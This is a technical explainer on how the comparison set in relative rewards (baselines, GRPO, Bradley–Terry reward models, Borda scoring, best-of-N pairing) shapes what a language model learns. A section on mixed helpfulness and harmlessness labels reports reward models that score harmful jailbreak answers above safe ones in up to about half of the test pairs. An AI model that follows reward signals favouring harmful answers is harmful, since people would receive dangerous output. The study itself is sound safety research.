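# How the comparison set in relative rewards shapes what a model learns to value

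## What a relative reward is and when its comparison set matters

A relative reward is a training signal that scores a language model's answer by comparing it with something else, such as a rival answer, the average of several answers or a field of competitors. Developers use relative rewards after a model has learned to predict text, to make it more helpful or better at reasoning. These rewards are appealing partly because relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

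An answer's comparison set is whatever the answer is measured against. In some cases, but not all, the choice of set changes what the model learns to value. "Value" here refers to the behaviours and trade-offs that training makes more likely and implies nothing about inner experience.

### The parts of the training loop

A prompt is the text given to the model, such as a maths problem or a request for a letter, and an answer is the complete text the model produces in response. The model is a policy, meaning that for each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Each answer has a reward, a number $r(x,y)$, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters so that some answers become more probable and others less.

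Rewards come from a judge or a verifier. A judge is a person or model that scores answers or chooses between them. Many developers train a reward model as the judge, a network that learns from human choices to score answers. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A verifier checks whether an answer is right or wrong. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also applies the word to judges that mark an answer against a rubric, but the narrower sense is more useful for separating right-or-wrong rewards from graded ones.

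A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before the reward is used to update the policy. The result, after any rescaling, is the advantage. The update pushes an answer's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty a policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

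### One answer, four scores

Take an answer that a judge would mark at 6 points. Its relative reward depends on the company it keeps.

| Comparison set | Calculation | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| A rival answer worth 5 | 6 beats 5 | a win |
| The group {6, 8, 8, 10} | 6 − 8 | −2 |
| The same group, with division by its standard deviation | −2 ÷ 1.41 | −1.41 |
| A fixed reference answer worth 4 | 6 − 4 | +2 |
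| A rating pool | share of opponents beaten | 100% against answers worth 3, 4 and 5; 0% against 7, 8 and 9 |

The two group scores use the operations of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The deviations from the mean of 8 are −2, 0, 0 and 2, their average square is 2, and the root of that is 1.41. (Averaging over three instead of four, as statisticians often do, would give −1.22.)

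Recording only whether an answer beat its rival discards the margin. Our 6-point answer wins whether the rival is worth 5 or 1. The group method also discards the margin when the group has only two answers. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference, so our answer gets +1 against either rival.

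For the scores of −2 and +2, the two methods train the same behaviour, even though one discourages an answer that the other reinforces.

### Why a baseline drops out of the average update

Fix a prompt and write the expected reward as $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises this sum fastest. Because $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$, that direction is

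$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

In words: sample an answer, find the change in parameters that would make it more probable, and take a step along it in proportion to the reward. This is the REINFORCE rule, which Williams published in 1992. Now subtract a baseline $b$ that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. The extra term is

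$$-\,b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; -\,b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; -\,b\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so if every answer gets the same reward, the updates sum to zero when each is weighted by its answer's probability.

Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between answers worth 6 and 10 points, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the 10-point answer. Sampling the 10-point answer moves the parameter by half that answer's advantage (its reward minus the baseline), and sampling the 6-point answer moves it by minus half its advantage. With no baseline, the two possible steps are +5 and −3, which average +1. With a baseline of 4, they are +3 and −1, which also average +1. With a baseline of 8, both steps are +1. Raising the baseline from 4 to 8 changes the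 6-point answer's advantage from +2 to −2, but the average step stays the same and only the spread around it changes.

A group's mean does not quite meet the condition, because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this is harmless, because subtracting the mean of all $G$ answers gives the advantage from subtracting the mean of the other $G-1$, scaled by the constant $(G-1)/G$. In the group above, the other three answers average 8.67, so the 6-point answer differs from their mean by −2.67, and three quarters of that is the −2 in the table.

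### The best policy under a KL penalty

The same invariance holds for the destination of training as well as for its steps. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt raises the expected reward of every policy by $c$, so the constant can never change which policy is best for that prompt. The KL penalty does not disturb this. With the penalty, training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

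and the solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as the starting point of their method, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contains a version of the proof. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding $c$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c/\beta)$, so the factor cancels.

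Suppose the reference policy gives answers worth 6, 8 and 10 points with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. With $\beta = 2$, the best policy gives them with probabilities of about 7%, 39% and 53%. With $\beta = 4$, the 8-point answer remains the most common, at 47% against 39% for the 10-point answer. A higher reward therefore means a higher ratio of final probability to reference probability, but not necessarily a higher final probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states its results in terms of this ratio for the same reason. Here, one answer "ranks above" another if its ratio is higher. Without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward.

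Rescaling is another matter. Multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same positive factor leaves the optimum alone, so dividing only the rewards by some number acts like multiplying $\beta$ by it. Divide the three rewards by 1.41 while $\beta$ stays at 2, and the 10-point answer ends at 45% instead of 53%. Vojnovic and Yun read GRPO's division in this way, as replacing $\beta$ by $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards: the more a policy concentrates on one answer, the weaker the effective penalty. (The penalty in GRPO's published form has a different gradient from the one above, so they find that its resting points do not follow the exponential formula exactly.)

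### Noise, prompt weight or ranking

Changing the comparison set may thus affect only the noise in training, or it may change how much each prompt counts or which answers rank highest. It helps to establish which of these applies before debating the change's merits.

Subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt changes the noise in the updates but not the average update or the best policy. It can still change where a single training run ends up. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picked the best action less than 1% of the time. They compared two baselines, half a point above and half a point below the one that minimises variance, so that the noise was equal in both cases. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the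 lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. A low baseline gives almost any sampled action a positive advantage, so training reinforces whatever the policy happened to do. The experiment was much simpler than training a language model, and it used natural policy gradient, a variant whose steps grow very large for improbable actions. It does show that two baselines can lead to different outcomes even when the average update and the variance are the same.

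The cancellation also requires that the answers come from the policy being updated. In large training systems, a slightly older or numerically different copy of the model often generates them. Developers correct for the mismatch by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy that generated it. Exact weights preserve the cancellation but can be very unstable, so developers commonly clip or truncate them. Han and Hu show that with clipped or truncated weights, adding a constant to every reward generally shifts the average update.

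Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, examine updates that drop the weights and rely on the KL penalty. Under these updates, the best policy stays unchanged only if the baseline has a particular value, which is given by the mean penalised reward of the answers to a prompt. Lowering the baseline by a constant also pushes the model to imitate the sampled answers, whether they are good or bad.

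Length weighting also breaks the derivation. If each answer's push shrinks with its length, equal pushes no longer cancel. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) derives the leftover term, which is the baseline times the gradient of the average weight. A higher baseline then favours longer answers whatever their quality, so the baseline no longer affects only noise.

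A method changes the relative weight of prompts when it multiplies each prompt's rewards by a different positive number. The order of answers within each prompt stays the same, but one set of parameters serves every prompt, so training trades gains on one prompt against losses on another. For example, an adjustment to the parameters might raise the expected reward by 1 point on a prompt whose rewards have a spread of 2, and lower it by 0.2 on a prompt whose rewards have a spread of 0.1. In raw points, the adjustment is worth +0.8. After division by the spreads, it is worth 0.5 − 2, or −1.5, so training moves the other way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the same distinction for right-or-wrong rewards, where dividing by the spread changes the objective but subtracting the mean does not. With graded rewards, the division can do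 more than reweight prompts, because each sampled group has its own spread.

Comparing answers against different opponents does not necessarily change their ranking. If every answer had one true score and the judge always chose the higher-scoring answer, a stronger pool would lower every answer's win rate but leave the order intact. The order can change when answers do well against some opponents and badly against others, as happens when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues use the Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a random one from the comparison distribution.

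Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to a rambling answer but only 40% prefer it to a terse one, while 60% prefer answer B to each. If four-fifths of the comparison pool is rambling answers and the rest is terse ones, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. If the proportions are reversed, A drops to 50% and B stays at 60%. With these scores as rewards in the exponential formula, training favours A in the first case and B in the second, even though people's preferences between any two answers haven't changed.

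## Bradley–Terry reward models and the pool of compared answers

When people disagree, an idealised fit of a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda score, even if developers never compute that score. Borda scores depend on which answers are compared, so the pool helps decide which answer training favours.

### From choices to scores

In symbols, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y$ to a rival $y'$ as

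$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means that judges choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. To fit the scores, developers collect comparisons in which an annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, and adjust the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big).$$

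Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the other, and large when it scores far below.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and no number of such comparisons can determine it. For example, scores of 3 and 5 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 105. These constants do not affect the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. However, the comparisons alone give no reason to trust a ranking of answers to different prompts by their raw scores.

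The formula also makes assumptions about the judges, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every answer has one fixed utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal error, and the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. Gaussian errors would give the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose fits are usually very similar, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Both models treat disagreement between annotators as error in perceiving the same utilities.

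### When the pool affects only precision

If judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with true utilities $u$, the expected loss for any pair is lowest when the fitted gap equals the true gap. Setting $r = u$ achieves this for every pair at once. Showing annotators some pairs ten times as often as others gives those pairs more weight in the loss, but it doesn't move the minimum, because the same scores minimize every term. With enough comparisons, the scores converge on the true utilities, up to an additive constant, whatever the pool.

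Some pools have too few comparisons to fit Bradley–Terry scores. The comparisons have to link all the answers into one connected network, because answers in separate clusters have no common scale, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Finite scores also require that, however the answers are divided into two groups, some answer in each group beats an answer in the other, a condition Ford published in 1957. An answer that won every comparison would violate this condition and get an infinite score, unless the fit included a small penalty on large scores.

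The pool also affects how many comparisons are needed to estimate the scores precisely. If judges prefer one answer with probability $p$, the comparison carries information proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for evenly matched answers and about 0.02 for answers 4 points apart. Sun and colleagues note that an answer typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ answers yield $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N \log N$ or more. Reward models can work with fewer because they compute scores from a numerical representation of the text, so a judgement about one answer also informs the scores of similar answers.

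This argument fails when judges really disagree. If two groups of judges each follow the Bradley–Terry formula but with different utilities, their pooled choices generally fit no single set of scores. Fang and colleagues explain that $n$ answers have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free differences in score, so ten answers have 45 probabilities and 9 differences. The terms of the loss then no longer share a minimum, so minimizing the total loss leaves errors on some pairs in order to reduce errors on others, and the pairs that annotators saw most often have the most weight.

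### The Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what day it was. The theorem describes how the reward model combines the effects of all this context into one score per answer.

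Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the comparison distribution. Developers draw both answers in each comparison independently from $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting ties as half, so that $P(y \succ y) = \tfrac12$. The Borda score of an answer is

$$B_D(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Now idealise the fit. Comparisons are unlimited, and every answer has its own score, which can move without disturbing the others. The loss becomes

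$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The theorem is that, for any two answers $y$ and $y'$ in the pool, any finite minimiser $r^*$ of this loss has $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $B_D(y) > B_D(y')$.

To prove it, differentiate with respect to the score of one answer $y$. An answer $z$ contributes $-P(y \succ z)\,(1 - \sigma)$ from the comparisons that $y$ wins and $(1 - P(y \succ z))\,\sigma$ from those it loses, where $\sigma$ stands for $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. These add up to $\sigma - P(y \succ z)$, so

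$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero. Since $D(y)$ is positive for every answer in the pool,

$$B_D(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big].$$

Call the right-hand side $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every answer, and it is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is. A higher Borda score therefore goes with a higher fitted score, and the reverse. ∎

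The proof requires every answer to be compared with the same mix of other answers, which independent draws guarantee. It does not cover other ways of choosing pairs, such as comparing the best of $N$ samples with the worst.

Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in the late 1920s while rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. The equation, which Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion, requires each player's expected number of wins under the fitted strengths to equal their actual number of wins. In a round-robin tournament, the ratings therefore rank the players by wins. The early authors assumed that the model described the players correctly. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and co-authors with stating the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues with applying it to training from human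 feedback. Their 2023 version assumes that developers pick pairs uniformly at random. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues includes the comparison distribution in the result, which makes the dependence on the pool explicit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small synthetic test of how far the theorem describes real reward models, whose parameters are shared between answers. The options were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, option $a$ was worth $a$ to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average worth was still $a$. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average worths. For example, an option at 0.79 has a Borda score of 0.89, while one at 0.9 has only 0.50 despite its higher average worth.

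Shared parameters can also make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference, which the Borda rule never does. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank $y^-$ above $y^+$ even when every annotator prefers $y^+$. The proof relies on a constructed case, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Three answers and a changing pool

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, and 40% rank them B > C > A. If the pool holds only A and B in equal numbers, A scores higher, because 60% of annotators prefer it. Now give C a share $c$ of the pool and let A and B split the rest equally. Answer A ties with itself, and 60% of annotators prefer it to B and to C. Answer B ties with itself, wins 40% of the time against A, and always beats C. Therefore

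$$B_D(A) = \tfrac{1-c}{2}(0.5 + 0.6) + 0.6c = 0.55 + 0.05c,$$

$$B_D(B) = \tfrac{1-c}{2}(0.4 + 0.5) + c = 0.45 + 0.55c.$$

Answer B overtakes A once $c$ exceeds 0.2.

| Share of C in the pool | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | tie |
| 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.63 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | B |

No one ranks answer C first, but its share of the pool changes how much each group's preference between A and B counts. The 60% who prefer A rank B directly below it, while the 40% who prefer B rank C between the two, so each extra copy of C widens B's lead over A in the second group.

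No set of scores matches all three comparisons, and the fitted rewards can even rank two answers in the opposite order from most annotators. When A, B and C each make up a third of the pool, B's fitted reward is about 0.31 points higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do, and that 78% prefer A to C, when 60% do.

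The exponential formula for the best policy uses these rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and $\beta = 0.2$. Rewards from the pool of A and B alone make A about 7.6 times as probable as B. Rewards from the pool of equal thirds make B about 4.6 times as probable as A.

### Broad acceptability and strong feeling

No annotator ranks answer B last, but 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability like B's over intense support from part of the population, and as penalising polarising answers. Critics object that the rule can reward blandness, since an answer everyone finds tolerable may outscore a distinctive one that many people love and many dislike.

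A hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows most clearly why it can be harmful to ignore how strongly people prefer an answer. A company trains an assistant to help school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for richer students, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

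If 80% of students lose 1 point of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points, the average student gains 3.2 points, yet 80% of direct comparisons favor the answer that omits it. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares would learn the average and score the answer that mentions the grant higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is its percentile in the pool, as each person ranks it, averaged over people. A 20-point gain in utility therefore counts only by the number of pool answers it moves the answer past. This means the 80–20 split alone doesn't determine whether mentioning the grant raises an answer's score. Suppose the richer students place the two versions of an answer only 10 percentiles apart, while the poorer students place them 50 apart. The mention then loses 0.08 from the first group (0.8 × 0.10) and gains 0.10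 from the second (0.2 × 0.50), so the version with the grant scores higher. This requires a varied pool, because if annotators only ever see the same answer with and without the grant, the majority's preference decides the result.

One argument for the Borda outcome is that percentiles limit any one person's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under mild conditions, the Borda order also matches the order of average utility if annotators' departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

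A developer who would rather maximise average utility cannot recover it from comparisons alone. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this with pairs of populations that produce identical data. In one, everybody values answer b at 0.69 points more than answer a. In another, half of the people value b at 4.61 points more and the other half at 0.65 points less. In both populations people choose a exactly a third of the time, but the average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second. More extreme versions make the discrepancy as large as one likes. Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can help, Halpern and colleagues report, because under some structural assumptions the linked answers reveal what types of people are in the population. (Other work bounds how much welfare is lost, or avoids scores altogether by training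 policies to win against each other.)

The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with equal thirds, the 60% who want A could falsely rank B last. B's score would fall from 0.63 to 0.43, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.57. The temptation is stronger for users who have to live with the resulting model than for annotators paid by the hour. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting, so switching rules would not remove the temptation.

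### Majority-vote labels

Many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores then follow a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote.

In the example, A beats both rivals, B beats only C, and C beats neither. Changing the share of C no longer moves A out of first place, because an answer that wins a majority against every rival beats those rivals and everything they beat. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so the 40% who rank A last have no influence on its score.

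Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters, in which 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Each answer wins one contest, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie, while the Borda rule puts C first. The ranking again depends on the pool. If B made up half of the pool and A and C a quarter each, majority labels would put A first, because A beats B.

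### Near-duplicates

A language model asked the same question many times tends to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of wordings has little to do with what people want, but each one increases its answer's share of the pool. In the three-answer example, extra paraphrases of C are enough to make B rank first.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate never changes which of the others wins. Conitzer and colleagues write that the Borda rule "badly violates" this condition. Under Borda, copies of an answer give extra credit to whatever beats it, rather than splitting its vote as they would in an election where each person names one favourite.

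Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates. Their example has three types of annotator, in proportions of 40%, 30% and 30%. Overall, annotators prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time. With one copy of each answer, a has the highest total of win probabilities (1.59, against 1.50 for b). An exact copy of c adds 0.64 to b's total but only 0.45 to a's, which puts b ahead by 2.14 to 2.04.

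They then tried a case with real text, in which GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "Describe Paris" and also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model trained on the original answers gave answers about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, answers about art scored highest on average. They built the case to expose the problem, and they say it does not show how often near-duplicates do harm in practice.

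Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Answers are points in this space, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the answers are. An answer's weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Each comparison between $y$ and $z$ counts in proportion to $w(y)\,w(z)$. For example, three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and its original share the remaining 0.42.

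With these weights, the fit is provably stable when near-duplicates are added, as long as annotators' utilities change smoothly with distance. In the Paris case, the average scores of the three topics barely changed. The weighted fit still ranks answers by a Borda score, but with $w$ instead of the sampling frequencies as the comparison distribution.

The result now depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer must specify when two answers count as close, instead of having to find duplicates. The developer also has to decide where the space of possible answers ends. A poor measure could place a correct instruction next to the same instruction with a "not" inserted, and the smoothness assumption would then fail where the difference matters most.

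### Mixing labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Hidden context can come from differences in annotators' instructions as well as differences between annotators. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged about half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the merged labels does not learn which criterion applied to which comparison.

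Siththaranjan and colleagues used this dataset to test distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of scores in place of a single number. One version fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ to each answer. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement that would remain however much data one collected.

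The method detected that the labels were mixed without being given that information. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores explained by the answers themselves and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the normal version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave lower figures throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the absolute values mean little, but in both versions the share was lowest for the combined labels.

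The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one. In the table, "cautious" means the researchers ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer identified |
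|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. This fits the Borda account, in which a large advantage in helpfulness can outweigh an objection to harm. Both models that learned a distribution of scores did slightly worse than the standard one until the researchers ranked answers cautiously. Caution works because an answer that is helpful but harmful draws conflicting labels, which widen its distribution and pull its lowest plausible score below that of a refusal. It reduced helpfulness by about two percentage points relative to the standard model.

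The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the effect on a finished model is untested. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution also gives a near-veto to whichever criterion scores an answer lowest, or whichever group of annotators objects to it most. This near-veto is easier to defend for harmful requests than for questions of taste or politics, where it would push the model even further towards answers that nobody minds.

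## How the two answers in a pair are chosen

The Borda theorem assumes that developers draw both answers independently from one pool and then ask a judge which is better. Developers often build pairs in other ways, which can stretch or shrink the differences in learned reward between good answers. If the two answers come from different models, the pairing rule can also change which answers score highest.

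### Common ways to build a pair

The simplest method samples two answers from a model and has a judge pick the better one. Alternatively, the developer samples $N$ answers and the judge picks the best as the chosen answer. The rejected answer is either a random one of the other $N-1$ or the worst of the batch. With $N=2$, both versions are the same as the simplest method. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe for pairing the best answer with the worst, which samples four answers per prompt, scores them with a judge model, and drops any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

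Another method needs no judge. A strong model writes every chosen answer and a weaker model writes every rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on the reasoning of a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the paper's open model worse, but pairing the same texts with worse answers provided a useful training signal.

### The reward as a log ratio

Suppose that, for a given prompt, chosen answers come from a distribution $p_+$ and rejected answers come independently from a distribution $p_-$. A pair with $y$ chosen and $z$ rejected has probability $p_+(y)\,p_-(z)$, and the reverse pair has probability $p_+(z)\,p_-(y)$. Among all comparisons of these two answers, the share in which $y$ is the chosen one is therefore

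$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(z)}{p_+(y)\,p_-(z) + p_+(z)\,p_-(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} - \log\frac{p_+(z)}{p_-(z)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(y) = \log p_+(y)/p_-(y)$. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, training recovers that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They also prove, as a partial converse, that whenever choice frequencies fit the Bradley–Terry formula, some pair of independent distributions would produce them.

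The log ratio measures how much more common an answer is among chosen answers than among rejected ones, whatever the reason. Suppose the chosen answers come from a strong model that is correct 70% of the time and uses bullet points 80% of the time, and the rejected answers come from a weak model for which those rates are 50% and 20%. If format and correctness are unrelated within each model, their contributions to the score can be summed. Being correct adds $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34$ and being incorrect adds $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$, while using bullet points adds 1.39 and omitting them subtracts 1.39. An incorrect answer with bullet points therefore scores 0.88, and a correct answer without them scores −1.05.

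When a judge picks between two random answers, the chosen and rejected answers are usually not independent, because whether an answer is chosen depends on the other answer. They are also not independent when each chosen answer is made by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit such data poorly. In one of their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

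### What best-of-N pairs reward

Let $F$ be an answer's quantile under the sampling policy, meaning the share of samples that are no better than it. Assume that the judge ranks answers consistently and that no single answer has much probability. The best of $N$ samples lies at or below quantile $F$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $F^N$. Its density is the derivative, $N F^{N-1}$, whereas the quantile of one random sample has density 1. If the rejected answer is an independent random sample, the reward is

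$$\log \frac{N F^{N-1}}{1} = (N-1)\log F + \log N.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it drops out. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of a separate batch of $N$, its density is $N(1-F)^{N-1}$, and the reward becomes $(N-1)\log\big(F/(1-F)\big)$.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the exact version for a finite set of answers. An answer with probability $p$ is the best of $N$ with probability $F^N - (F-p)^N$, which approaches $p\,N F^{N-1}$ as $p$ shrinks, in agreement with the formula above. (They write the gaps as growing with $N$ instead of $N-1$, and leave the difference in a bounded remainder.)

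With $N=4$, the two rewards are:

| Quantile $F$ | Best against a random answer, $3\log F$ | Best against an independent worst, $3\log(F/(1-F))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.91 | −6.59 |
| 0.5 | −2.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | 6.59 |
| 0.99 | −0.03 | 13.79 |

When rejected answers are picked at random, the model learns to avoid bad answers but hardly learns to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th adds 0.29 points when the rejected answer is random, compared with 7.19 when it is the worst of a batch.

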